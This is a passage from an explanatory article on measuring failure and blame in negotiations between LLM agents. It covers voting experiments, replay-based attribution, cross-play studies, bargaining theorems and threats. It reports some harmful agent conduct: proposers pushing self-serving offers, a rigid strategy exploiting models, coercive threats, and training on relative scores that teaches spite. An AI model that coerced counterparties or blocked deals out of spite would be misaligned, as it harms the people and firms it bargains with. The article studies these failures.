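| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 | 56 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 | 29 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The proposer could have done even better for its own group with the other compromise, which would have given it 57 points instead of the request's 51. It would also have left everyone better off than under the fallback, but neither compromise reached the ballot.

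Total points are misleading here too. The offered plan has the largest joint surplus, but only because the other two groups' gains outweigh the requester's nine-point loss. The requested plan is the best of those that leave no group below its fallback, so the three groups together lost 44 points.

If the proposer expected the other compromise to pass, its own offer would earn it 20 points more than that compromise if the requester voted yes and 16 fewer if the requester voted no. The offer was therefore worth making only if there was at least a 44 percent chance that the requester would vote yes, even though a yes vote meant a loss for the requester's own group.

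Ali's main experiment had 60 such games, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B in all three roles. In every game, the requester asked for a plan that benefited everyone. Two copies of the proposer then received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received a count of how many groups would gain from each plan. The voters never received these counts.

| Was a mutually beneficial plan passed? | Games |
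|---|---|
| Only with the counts | 26 |
| Only without the counts | 1 |
| Both times | 5 |
| Neither time | 28 |

The counts raised mutually beneficial agreements from 6 of 60 to 31 of 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points, with a conservative 95 percent interval of 18.8 to 58.5. All 37 offers that helped everyone passed. The other 83 offers would each have left the requester's group with fewer points, and the requester voted against all of them. So no deal in this experiment failed because a representative rejected an offer that would have helped its own group.

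The proposer seems to have made bad offers because it went for a high payoff without taking the requester's vote into account. It probably didn't misread the payoffs. In a screening test, the model identified its own best plan in 11 of 12 cases and voted correctly in all 12 cases where its vote decided the result.

With the counts, the model did only about as well as a proposer that picked at random, and without them it did far worse. As Ali points out, two of the four plans benefited everyone, so random picks would offer a mutual gain half the time. Always putting the requested plan to a vote would have offered one in all 60 games. The counts also made the task easy, because the proposer only had to choose a plan marked "3", and it may have done so without reasoning about the votes.

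The result covers one model, a short list of plans and one final offer per game. Ali did not test whether the counts would help when payoffs are private or when a committee includes different models. Ali also designed later experiments in response to earlier ones and did not adjust the statistics for all the comparisons.

### Changing the voting rule

In an earlier experiment, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, only one of which benefited everyone. The model played each game under majority rule and under unanimity, with two versions of the messages, which gives 24 votes under each rule.

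Majority rule passed 15 of the 24 offers, and each of those 15 left a group below its fallback. Unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. An evaluator who counted only impasses would therefore prefer majority rule, although it replaced failed talks with harmful deals. Across these games and six others in which interests were aligned, unanimity raised the worst-off group's payoff by about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

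Under unanimity, the other representatives never proposed the compromise in their 24 counteroffers, and the proposer put it to a vote only twice. The votes look much like those in the Qwen games, with one representative blocking a harmful offer. But here the proposer had not ignored a good suggestion from the others, so it would be unfair to blame only the proposer.

### What a log of offers can show

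Distinguishing these cases requires a record of every offer, including the ones that failed. With the payoff tables, a program can mark each offer that would have left everyone better off than the fallback, along with who made it and who rejected it. It can also list the beneficial packages nobody proposed. Final scores can't replace this record, since GPT-4o and the human players in Qian and colleagues' chip game captured similar totals with very different offers.

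A marked offer still needs checking, because rejecting it may not have caused the loss. Suppose the supplier rejects a high price with fast delivery in the second round because it hopes for something better, then accepts the same package in the fourth. If the delay doesn't reduce either party's payoff, the rejection did no harm. If the talks fail instead, we can't tell from the log whether the buyer would have withdrawn the offer anyway or whether a different supplier would have accepted it.

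Not every missed package counts equally against both sides. In the purchase, either firm could have suggested a high price with fast delivery. In Ali's game, the requester could only ask for a plan, while the proposer could put one to a vote. The evaluator has to record who was allowed to make which offers before counting a party's silence as a failure.

### Changing one agent at a time

Agents are easier to compare when the opponent is held fixed, as in *TERMS-Bench*, which reuses the same simulated opponents and random draws for every model. If one model closes more deals than another, the difference must come from the models or from randomness in their outputs. But if the opponent is so stubborn that every model fails, the test can't show how much of the loss the opponent caused.

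An evaluator can also rerun a failed negotiation from a certain point with one agent replaced. If a new supplier usually closes the deal from there and the original supplier usually doesn't, the supplier's conduct made a difference with that buyer. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar method, C3, which keeps the agent but samples other messages or actions it could have chosen at that point. C3 was developed for agents with a common goal, so an evaluator of negotiations would have to choose one, such as joint surplus.

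Ali used a simple version of this approach. Given the recorded histories of the 12 conflict games under unanimity, GPT-4.1 proposed the compromise once under the standard instructions and nine times with an aid that included a count of the groups that would gain and an instruction to expect votes to follow interests. The compromise was therefore still available at the last step, although Ali didn't hold new votes on these offers.

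Assigning blame from replays requires a rule. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) proposes one for teams of agents that share a task. The method replaces one action at a time with the ideal action and reruns everything after it. The responsible agent is the one that took the earliest action whose correction turns failure into success.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model make a decision again instead of supplying the ideal one. This avoids having to know the best move, but rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so a buyer's opening greeting could seem important merely because each rerun gives the supplier another chance to accept. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still has a statistically detectable effect on the result.

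These rules can assign fault to different parties for the same failure. Suppose the buyer rejects a high price with fast delivery in the third round, the supplier rejects the same package in the fifth, and time runs out. Accepting at either point would have saved the deal. The buyer is at fault under the earliest-step rule, but the supplier is at fault under the latest-step rule if it would often have accepted on a second try. Both rules help an engineer find a step to repair, but it is hard to see why fault should depend on which of two equally harmful refusals came first.

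The answer also depends on the definition of success. If success means any agreement, changing the requester's "no" in Ali's game would count as a correction. If it means an agreement that leaves nobody below their fallback, only changing the offer would.

### Running every model against every other

A single negotiation may say little about a model's usual contribution. The alternative is to run every pair in cross-play and look for models whose results are poor with many partners:

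result = overall average + one agent's effect + the other agent's effect + effect of the pairing + chance

Self-play can't separate these effects, because the same model is on both sides.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, used cross-play to build an empirical meta-game. Nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple rule-based agents negotiated over how to divide items that each side valued differently. Each player in the meta-game chooses an agent to negotiate for it, and its payoff is what that agent typically earns against the agent it faces. The researchers then looked for equilibria, where no player would gain by choosing a different agent.

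The measures were regret, welfare and envy-freeness. Regret is how much a firm could gain by switching agents while the others keep theirs. Welfare covers what all sides get, and a division is envy-free if no side would rather have another's share.

An agent can do well on welfare but badly on regret. Suppose two flexible agents in the nine-package purchase reach the deal worth 60 points to each side. A rigid agent facing a flexible one gets 80 while the flexible one gets 30, and two rigid agents get 30 each. If every firm sends a flexible agent, welfare is as high as it can be, but each firm has a regret of 20 because it could have earned 80 by sending a rigid agent instead.

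In the study by Smithline and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models that a test with only accommodating partners could have missed. Adding strategic guidance to the prompt in stages also reduced blatant mistakes, so whoever wrote the prompt may be responsible for part of a model's apparent contribution.

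Companies have since replaced these models, and later studies apply cross-play to newer ones. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had 15 agents play 1,049 games in which one agent, the asker, requests money from another, the holder. The holder starts with $100 and is told to keep as much as possible. The holder's identity explained 47 percent of the variation in the amount transferred, the asker's 2 percent, and the particular pairing about 3 percent.

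These percentages depend on who takes part. Without the three holders that gave away almost nothing and two agents that the researchers had trained to persuade, the split narrowed to 22 percent for the holder and 4 percent for the asker. The rules also make this result more likely, since a holder can keep everything by refusing every request. Because the money only moves from one agent to the other, there is no joint surplus to lose, and the study measures who determines the transfer.

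Its training experiment comes closer to testing cause directly. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate other agents in each role, then paired the trained and untrained versions. The untrained asker got 90.6 percent of the money from the untrained holder and none from the trained one. Training the asker raised those figures only to 99.0 and 2.1 percent.

Liang and Xu's supply contracts do have a joint surplus. The table gives the share that pairs of flagship models captured, ignoring delay.

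| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 98.7%* | above 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7%* | 99.8% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.9% | 94.0% | 98.7% |

*Average of both directions.

Liang and Xu attribute the losses between different models mainly to Qwen as a seller. Qwen was the seller in both weak pairings and in all three contracts between different flagships that left a firm with an expected loss. But when Qwen sold to a copy of itself, the pair captured 98.7 percent of the surplus. So the loss seems to come from pairing a Qwen seller with another company's buyer. Most of it would disappear if another model were the seller or if Qwen were also the buyer.

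### When either side could have prevented it

The same thing can happen in a single negotiation, for example when each side arrives with a demand the other won't accept. Suppose talks fail only if the buyer and the supplier both refuse a good package. Both did refuse, but each would refuse only 30 percent of the time if it decided again. Rerunning one side's decision lowers the chance of failure from 100 to 30 percent, a reduction of 70 points. The two sides' reductions add up to 140 points, but rerunning both decisions lowers the chance only to 9 percent, a reduction of 91 points.

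The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes the double counting by averaging each side's effect over the possible orders of rerunning the decisions. Rerunning the buyer's decision removes 70 points of risk if it is done first and 21 if it is done after the supplier's, so the buyer's share is the average, 45.5 points. The supplier's share is the same. Shah tested a program for estimating Shapley values on an artificial process with this structure, and the program gave shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

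*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) divides responsibility differently. It uses a definition by Chockler and Halpern, under which an agent's responsibility depends on the size of the joint cause and how much of it the agent contributed.

An equal split follows from the symmetry of the example and doesn't show that both sides behaved equally badly. The buyer might have made several concessions before refusing, while the supplier had made none. The payoffs and replays don't determine whether that history obliged the supplier to give way, which is a question about fair conduct. The firm that sent the buyer can still learn from the replays that a different buyer would probably have closed the deal, even if it was the supplier who behaved unreasonably.

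## Can a single failed negotiation be called a mistake?

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $80 for an item and the seller would take as little as $60. If they fail to agree, together they lose $20. Whether either of them made a mistake is less clear. Neither knew the other's limit, and a buyer who always offers enough to be sure of a deal will overpay most sellers. Both may have used the strategy that earns them the most on average, even though it sometimes prevents a deal, as it did here.

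An evaluator can establish the loss from the two limits alone, but to call it a mistake, they must also show that one of the parties had a better choice given what it knew at the time.

### Before, during and after the talks

Economists can judge the efficiency of a bargaining procedure at three stages. Ex ante efficiency concerns what the parties can expect before they learn their own values. Interim efficiency concerns what they can expect when each knows its own value but not the other's. Ex post efficiency concerns the outcome once everyone's values are known.

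Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, combine these stages with the choice of whether to respect incentive constraints, which produces six concepts of efficiency. Respecting the constraints means comparing a procedure only with others that give people a reason to be honest about what they privately know. An evaluator who uses both payoff sheets to find the best possible deal is applying ex post efficiency without incentive constraints.

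Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), shows how the constraints can prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. An item is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $100 or $20 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. A sale would benefit both unless the values are $80 and $20. Suppose a mediator asks each side for its value and sets the price halfway between the answers. If the buyer is honest, an owner with a value of $0 who also answers honestly sells for $10 or $50 and gains $30 on average. If he claims a value of $80 instead, he sells for $90 half the time and otherwise not at all, for an average gain of $45, so he has a reason to lie. If a buyer with a value of $100 lies too, they miss a sale that would have gained them $100 in total.

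The mediator can make honesty more profitable than lying by sometimes calling off the sale when one side claims to be reluctant. The table compares three such plans. "Eager" means an owner with a value of $0 or a buyer with a value of $100, and "reluctant" means an owner with a value of $80 or a buyer with a value of $20. Two eager parties always trade, at $50.

| Chance of a sale when only one side is eager | Average gain if eager | Average gain if reluctant | Average gain before learning one's value | Positive-ZOPA pairs that miss a deal |
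|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 | $16.67 | 11% |
| 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 | $15.63 | 25% |
| 1/2 | $25.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 | 33% |

The plan in the top row is ex ante efficient under the incentive constraints, because no plan that keeps both sides honest offers both of them more before they learn their values. But a reluctant owner would prefer the plan in the bottom row. All three plans are interim efficient, since switching between them always makes either the eager or the reluctant parties worse off. None is ex post efficient, because each sometimes calls off a sale that both sides want. Someone who saw only one cancelled sale could not tell whether the mediator was using the best plan available or a carelessly chosen one.

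### A good strategy that often fails

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple procedure without a mediator. The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two prices. Otherwise, they don't trade.

In the standard case, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. (One unit could be $100.) One equilibrium of this game is linear, which means that each side's price rises in a straight line with its value or cost:

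buyer's offer = 2v/3 + 1/12

seller's offer = 2c/3 + 1/4

The buyer's formula comes from weighing two effects. In this equilibrium the seller's offers lie evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises an offer b slightly, it gains a few extra deals, each worth v − b. But it also pays half of the increase in every deal it would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to b − 1/4. The best offer balances the two:

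v − b = (b − 1/4) ÷ 2

Solving for b gives the buyer's formula, and the same reasoning gives the seller's.

If one unit is $100, a buyer with a limit of $80 offers $61.67 and a seller with a cost of $60 asks for $65, so they miss the deal described at the start of this section. An offer of $65 would have closed it, but the buyer doesn't know which seller it faces. Averaged over all the sellers it might meet, the buyer earns $15.13 by offering $61.67, $15.00 by offering $65, and $11.34 by offering the full $80. The buyer therefore made its best available offer even though it missed this deal.

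Given these two offers, the parties trade only if v − c is at least 1/4. The possible pairs of cost and value form a square with sides of length 1. The pairs with a positive ZOPA fill a triangle with two sides of length 1 and an area of 1/2. The pairs that trade fill a smaller triangle with two sides of length 3/4 and an area of 9/32. So 9/16 of the pairs with a positive ZOPA reach a deal, and the other 7/16, or 43.75 percent, do not.

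The average gap between value and cost is 1/3 in the large triangle. In the small one it is 1/4 + (3/4 ÷ 3) = 1/2. Multiplying each average by its area gives the expected surplus:

possible surplus = 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

realised surplus = 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64

The parties therefore lose 15.6 percent of the possible surplus. They miss a much larger share of the possible deals, because the missed deals are worth less, about $12 on average compared with $50 for a completed one.

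*The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which subjects captured a large portion of the gains from trade and behaved in a way that broadly resembled the linear equilibrium. The same rules also have many other equilibria, some of them far less efficient. If every buyer offers 0 and every seller asks for 1, nobody can gain by changing only their own offer, and nobody ever trades. So showing that each side's choice was a best response to the other's doesn't rule out a bargaining failure, because two sides can meet that condition and still lose all the gains from trade.

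### Why better rules would not help

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in the uniform case the parties would do no better if they could talk or make several offers instead of submitting sealed ones. Under any rules, if both sides play an equilibrium and either can refuse to take part, the average gap between value and cost in completed trades must be at least 1/2.

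A buyer with a high value can always imitate one with a low value, so the rules have to leave the high-value buyer enough profit to make imitation unattractive. The same is true of a seller with a low cost. That profit has to come out of the gains from trade, and a trade in which the buyer's value only slightly exceeds the seller's cost adds less to those gains than to the profit needed to keep both sides honest.

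If every pair with a positive ZOPA traded, the average gap would be only 1/3. The rules have to raise it to 1/2 by leaving out the smallest gaps. Leaving out gaps below some level t makes the average t + (1 − t)/3, which equals 1/2 when t is 1/4. This is the cut-off in the linear equilibrium, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other pattern of trades that meets the requirement has a larger expected surplus. Even under the best policy the two sides could have, then, 43.75 percent of pairs with a positive ZOPA can end in impasse.

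Their general theorem is that no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure trades in every case where the buyer values the item more than the seller does, provided that:

- The two values are independent, and each party knows only its own.
- Each value can fall anywhere in some range, with no gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both parties care about average gains and are neutral towards risk.
- Each party can stay out if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose by taking part.
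- Nobody outside the negotiation adds money.

The theorem also covers long conversations. A mediator could ask two parties for their values, work out what they would have done after an hour of talk, and carry it out directly. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it allowed Myerson and Satterthwaite to prove the result for all procedures by studying only those in which the parties answer a mediator honestly. An outside subsidy would solve the problem, but in the uniform case it would have to be at least 1/6 per negotiation, which is as much as the whole possible surplus.

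An evaluator needs to check the theorem's conditions before citing it. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 achieves every beneficial trade, so any missed deal was avoidable. A test with only a few possible payoff sheets may be like this. The result can also depend on who owns the item at the start. In Myerson's example, if the person with a value of $20 or $100 had been the original owner, a mediator could have achieved every beneficial sale by proposing $50. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, change the assumption about how people value money and find that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the parties' preferences too strongly.

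The theorem also assumes that both sides play an equilibrium, and language models may not. Two agents that simply offered their true limits would trade whenever the ZOPA was positive and so realise the full surplus. But a firm could then profit by sending a less honest agent, since a buyer's best reply to an honest seller is to offer two thirds of its value. Crawford's (2015) *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* replaces equilibrium with a model of people who think only a few steps ahead about each other. Under a similar honesty requirement, he finds that Myerson and Satterthwaite's description of the best procedures still broadly holds.

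Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as context for the gains that even their strongest models failed to realise. The theorem is fair background, but it doesn't show that any of those losses was unavoidable. Showing that would require calculating the lowest attainable impasse rate for the price ranges in their test. The uniform example can't replace that calculation, even when the numbers look alike. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* estimates that, for the median product on eBay, 43 percent of negotiations end in an impasse even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This almost equals the 43.75 percent above, but buyers and sellers on eBay have different values and follow different rules, so the match is probably a coincidence.

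### One negotiation or many

In a single negotiation, a terrible strategy can score 100 percent and a good one 0. Suppose a buyer offers $90 regardless of what the item is worth to it. If the item is worth $95 and the seller's cost is $60, they trade at $77.50 and realise the full surplus, so the negotiation scores 100 percent. If the item is worth only $20, the same trade leaves the buyer $57.50 worse off. Against sellers who follow the linear strategy, this buyer loses about $23 per negotiation on average, while a buyer who also follows the linear strategy gains about $7.

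One remedy is to draw many pairs of limits at random and score the average, but this takes more negotiations than one might expect. With 100 draws in the uniform case, the 95 percent margin of error for the average realised surplus is about 29 percent of the possible surplus. Most of that margin comes from chance differences between draws, because some batches of 100 contain more valuable deals than others. The evaluator can remove much of this variation by averaging the loss in each draw, which is the possible surplus minus the realised surplus. The margin then falls to about 7 percentage points with 100 draws and about 2 with 1,000. A strategy that realises 84 percent of the possible surplus would be hard to tell apart from one that realises 75 percent after 100 draws, but not after 1,000.

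More draws don't help if they come from the wrong distribution. Suppose the buyer with a limit of $80 can make only one offer, and the seller must accept it or walk away. If the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best offer is $40. If the cost is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $80, the best offer is $70, and no seller would accept $40. So the same $40 offer to the same seller can be the best choice or a hopeless one, depending on what the buyer has reason to believe about the seller's cost.

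So an evaluator who wants to criticise the offer has to tell the agent the distribution or accept that the score also measures how well the agent guessed it. Liang and Xu put the distribution in their prompts. A model in Bergemann and colleagues' haggling game could look up past prices for the item but had to infer the seller's likely minimum from them. A failure in that game might reflect a sensible strategy based on a poor guess.

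### Errors the agent could have seen

A few choices are wrong no matter what the agent believes about the other side, and an evaluator can identify them in a single negotiation using only what the agent knew.

The clearest mistake is accepting a deal worth less than the fallback. A buyer with a limit of $80 that pays $85 would have done better to walk away, and it can tell this without knowing the seller's cost. A firm may defend such a deal by saying that it lost $5 to win a valuable trading partner, which is a good defence if the two will trade again. If the task is a single purchase and the prompt states the limit as absolute, no later gain can offset the loss.

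The evaluator should judge the deal by its expected value when the agent accepted it. Someone who orders 80 units because average demand is 80, and then sells only 50, may lose money without having made an error. Myerson and Satterthwaite's participation condition likewise requires only that neither party expect a loss on average, so either may still lose in some outcomes.

Refusing a final offer that beats the fallback is also a mistake when nothing else is at stake. If the seller asks for $70 in the last round, the buyer with a limit of $80 gains $10 by accepting and nothing by refusing, whatever the seller's cost. In an earlier round, the buyer may reasonably refuse the same price in the hope of a better offer. The evaluator therefore has to check that the agent knew the round was the last.

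The refusal can be justified if it builds a reputation that gets the buyer better prices later. If turning down a price of $70 today lets the buyer pay $3 less in each of its next four purchases, the buyer gives up $10 now and gains $12 later. To rule this out, the evaluator can use a single negotiation that no future partner will see, and say so in the prompt. Otherwise a model might reasonably take other suppliers into account, as a real purchasing agent would.

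A prior commitment is a more difficult defence. Suppose the buyer's firm has announced that it never pays more than $65, and many sellers have lowered their prices as a result. Losing the deal at $70 is then the cost of a policy that saves the firm money in other negotiations. This defence works only if the seller knew about the announcement before setting its price, and if the firm would lose something by making an exception. If the agent made up the limit halfway through and never mentioned it, the limit can't have influenced the seller's price, so refusing $70 cost the buyer $10 and gained it nothing.

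An agent can also pass over a package that it has good reason to think both sides prefer. In the five-issue purchase, suppose the supplier has said that it wants a long contract and the buyer wants one too, but the buyer signs a medium one. The buyer's own sheet and the supplier's message show that a better package was probably available. The supplier may have been bluffing, but once everything else was settled, the buyer had little to lose by asking. This check works best on the final choice, because earlier in the talks the buyer might have kept quiet as a tactic.

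The parties can also gain this knowledge after the talks have failed. When the sealed offers of $61.67 and $65 become public, anyone who knows the two formulas can work backwards to the limits of $80 and $60. Both parties can then see that a price of $70 would suit them. The original strategies depend partly on the rule against reopening the talks, even though leaving at this point looks absurd. If the parties could always try again, a buyer would have less to lose by starting with a low offer.

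*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models parties who can't commit to stop bargaining. They must reveal some private information before they can agree, and trade often occurs only after a costly delay. So an agent that stops because the rules require it has not made an error. Stopping is an error if the agent is free to continue at no cost, has no reputation to protect and knows that the deal it is leaving would benefit both sides.

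### What to compare the result with

Most failed negotiations contain none of these errors, so to judge them the evaluator needs a benchmark for how well the parties could have done. In the uniform case, the candidate benchmarks differ considerably.

| How the parties bargain | Positive-ZOPA pairs that miss a deal | Share of full surplus |
|---|---|---|
| They make every beneficial trade | 0% | 100% |
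| Sealed offers, linear equilibrium | 43.75% | 84.4% |
| A fixed price of 1/2, which either side can refuse | 50% | 75% |
| One side, picked at random, makes a single final offer | 50% | 75% |

Full surplus is the right benchmark for measuring what the parties lost, because it needs no assumptions about how they think, but it is a poor standard for judging their conduct. In the uniform case, the best attainable result under private information is 84.4 percent of the full surplus. If a pair realises 70 percent, private information accounts for 15.6 of the 30 percentage points lost, and the pair could in principle have recovered the other 14.4.

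How much surplus traders must lose because of private information depends on the distribution of their values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best attainable result is always at least half of the full surplus. No higher guarantee is possible, because some distributions bring the best result down to that level. Previously, researchers knew only that the guarantee lay between 31.7 and 73.6 percent. A pair that realises 55 percent of the full surplus might therefore be close to the best attainable result under one distribution and far below it under another.

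Larsen found that private information explains only a small part of the loss in the used-car auctions, so the choice between these benchmarks makes little difference there. Many economists avoid the question. According to VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, nearly every academic study of bargaining data assumes that bargaining is efficient, which implies that negotiations fail only when there is nothing to gain from a deal.

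The best attainable result can be difficult to calculate, so a simpler rule may serve as a minimum standard. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value, a suitable fixed price loses at most half of the full surplus. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) analyses the rule in the last row of the table, under which the party chosen to make the offer picks the price that maximises its expected profit. In some cases this rule realises less than half of the full surplus, so it guarantees less than the best procedure. But if two agents can talk for ten rounds and still do worse on average than a posted price, private information can hardly explain their result.

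These benchmarks all score the two agents as a pair. To judge one agent, the evaluator can hold the opponent's strategy fixed and compare the agent with a reference policy, as *TERMS-Bench* does. However, that reference policy observes the opponent's cues directly, while a model has to infer them from messages.

A reference policy also lets evaluators score a single negotiation more fairly. They can calculate how much each of the agent's choices reduced its expected payoff, instead of counting the surplus lost in that case. For the buyer with a limit of $80, facing sellers who follow the linear strategy, the offer of $61.67 has an expected loss of zero. Offering $65 would have closed the deal, but it lowers the buyer's expected payoff by 13 cents, and offering $80 lowers it by $3.78.

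## What do threats and incompatible demands look like in the score?

An agent that refuses a reasonable offer may be trying to frighten the other side into making a better one. If the tactic works, the two sign a deal with no lost surplus and perfect efficiency. Efficiency falls only if the other side refuses too and the agent carries out its threat.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob's place in the market is worth $300 to whichever of them has it, and the advertising would cost him $500.

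| What happens | Alice | Bob | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice makes the threat and Bob leaves | +$300 | −$300 | 0 |
| Bob stays and Alice backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob stays and Alice runs the advertising | −$100 | −$500 | −$600 |

If Bob gives in 95 percent of the time and Alice carries out her threat the rest of the time, the average joint loss is only $30. Bob loses $310 on average, and most of that goes to Alice.

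Comparing Bob's payoff with his fallback reveals the problem only if the evaluator chooses the right fallback. If the fallback is what Bob had before Alice approached him, leaving the market makes him $300 worse off and counts as a below-fallback agreement. If the fallback is the $500 loss he would take by refusing, the same deal looks like a gain of $200. An evaluator who wants to detect coercion should therefore use the position Bob would have been in without the threat. It also helps to count how many threats each agent makes, how often the other side gives in, and how often the agent carries out its threats.

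### A demand that fails against itself

Suppose two agents have to divide 100 points, and each gets 0 if they don't agree. Hard agents insist on 60, which is a simple kind of threat because the other agent must accept 40 or both get nothing. Accommodating agents accept 40 from a hard agent and split evenly with each other.

| | Against a hard agent | Against an accommodating agent |
|---|---|---|
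| A hard agent gets | 0 | 60 |
| An accommodating agent gets | 40 | 50 |

If a share p of the agents are hard and they meet at random, the average payoffs are:

hard agent = 60 × (1 − p)

accommodating agent = 50 × (1 − p) + 40 × p = 50 − 10p

A pair loses surplus only when both agents are hard, and then it loses everything, so the average loss is p². When p is 0.2, the two tactics average the same score, 48 points, and the average loss is 4 percent.

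A firm earns more by sending a hard agent when fewer than 20 percent of agents are hard, and more by sending an accommodating one when the share is higher. If firms switch to whichever pays better, the share of hard agents should settle at about 20 percent. An evaluator who tested random pairs would then report an efficiency of 96 percent, the same as copies of GPT-5 reached in the job negotiation, even though a fifth of the agents would be using a tactic that destroys the whole surplus when both sides use it. If one of these hard agents became popular and its share rose to 80 percent, the average loss would be 64 percent.

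If tested only with accommodating partners, the hard agent would score perfect efficiency and get the higher payoff. Self-play would reveal the problem, because two copies of the agent would realise none of the surplus. A table of each agent's results against every agent, including itself, is therefore more useful than the average over all pairs.

Larger demands lead to more lost surplus. If hard agents insist on d points and accommodating agents accept whatever is left, the two tactics earn the same average score when the share of hard agents is p = (d − 50) ÷ 50.

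| Hard agents demand | Share of hard agents at which both tactics pay the same | Average payoff | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 10% | 49.5 | 1% |
| 60 | 20% | 48 | 4% |
| 70 | 40% | 42 | 16% |
| 80 | 60% | 32 | 36% |

An agent can make a hard demand without being aggressive by nature. Demanding 60 has a higher expected payoff than accommodating for any agent that thinks the chance of meeting a hard opponent is below 20 percent. Suppose two agents each put that chance at 10 percent. Each expects 54 points from demanding 60 and 49 from accommodating, so both demand 60 and get nothing. Neither made a mistake given what it believed, so neither is at fault under the standard from the previous section.

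### Four causes of the same loss

Clifton calls this miscoordination, and lists it among four causes of conflicts that leave every party worse off than it could have been. Another is private information, which explains why sensible traders sometimes miss a sale. A third is that agents may be unable to commit to an agreement. Two countries that dispute an indivisible holy site might both prefer a coin toss to a war, but the loser of the toss would have no reason to accept the result. The fourth is that some agents have conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, which make conflict less bad for them, so they prefer fewer deals to conflict.

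All four could make the division of 100 points fail.

| Cause | How the talks might fail | What an evaluator could try |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | One agent wrongly thinks the other can afford to accept 10 | Show each side the other's payoffs |
| Inability to commit | They agree on 50 each, but both back out for fear that the other will | Make agreements binding |
| Miscoordination | Each commits to 60 before it sees the other's demand | Let one side see the other's demand first |
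| Conflict-prone preferences | One agent would rather both got nothing than accept 40 | Offer it that choice outside a negotiation |

The pair loses 100 points in every row, so we can't tell these causes apart from the surplus score alone. The test's design can rule out some of them. Making offers binding rules out an inability to commit, and showing both parties the full payoff table rules out private information about payoffs.

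A badly chosen score can also produce one of these causes, spite. Clifton warns that selecting agents for how well they do relative to their opponents may encourage it. Suppose training rewards an agent for the difference between its points and its opponent's. If it accepts a deal that gives it 40 points and its opponent 60, its reward is −20. If it blocks the deal, both get nothing and its reward is 0. The agent therefore learns to give up 40 points to stop its opponent from getting 60.

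Fixing one cause can make another worse. Binding commitments would let two countries honour the result of a coin toss, but they would also let two agents each lock in a demand for 60.

### Two agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents can make incompatible demands even if each is trying to be fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using agents that learned to play simple games through reinforcement learning. These agents were not language models and could not discuss what to do.

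In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose B or S at the same time. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both choosing B gives the larger total, while both choosing S gives more to the player who does worse. If they use a coin toss that both can see to decide between B and S, they average 3 and 1.5 points, which gives the largest Nash product. The three standards of fairness therefore favor different outcomes, but all three outcomes are better for both players than a mismatch.

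The players knew each other's payoffs, and neither could gain from a mismatch. A failure in this game therefore can't be due to private information or to the temptation to cheat.

Stastny and colleagues compared agents that had trained separately with agents that had trained together. They used two games in which the players could disagree about what was fair and two with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed, and 1 meant the pair had done as well as possible by at least one of the standards in use, so the researchers did not penalise agents for choosing one standard over another.

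Separately trained agents usually cooperated when there was one obvious way to do so. In the other games, separately trained agents with the same standard of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse.

The published scores for one of these games show how large the drop could be. Two players move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins can be collected only by both players together, and collecting these produces the largest total but benefits one player more. Each player can also collect coins of its own colour. Some agents tried to maximise the total. Others also valued equality, so they would sometimes let the player who gained less take its own coins.

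| First player's standard | Second player wants the largest total | Second player also values equality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
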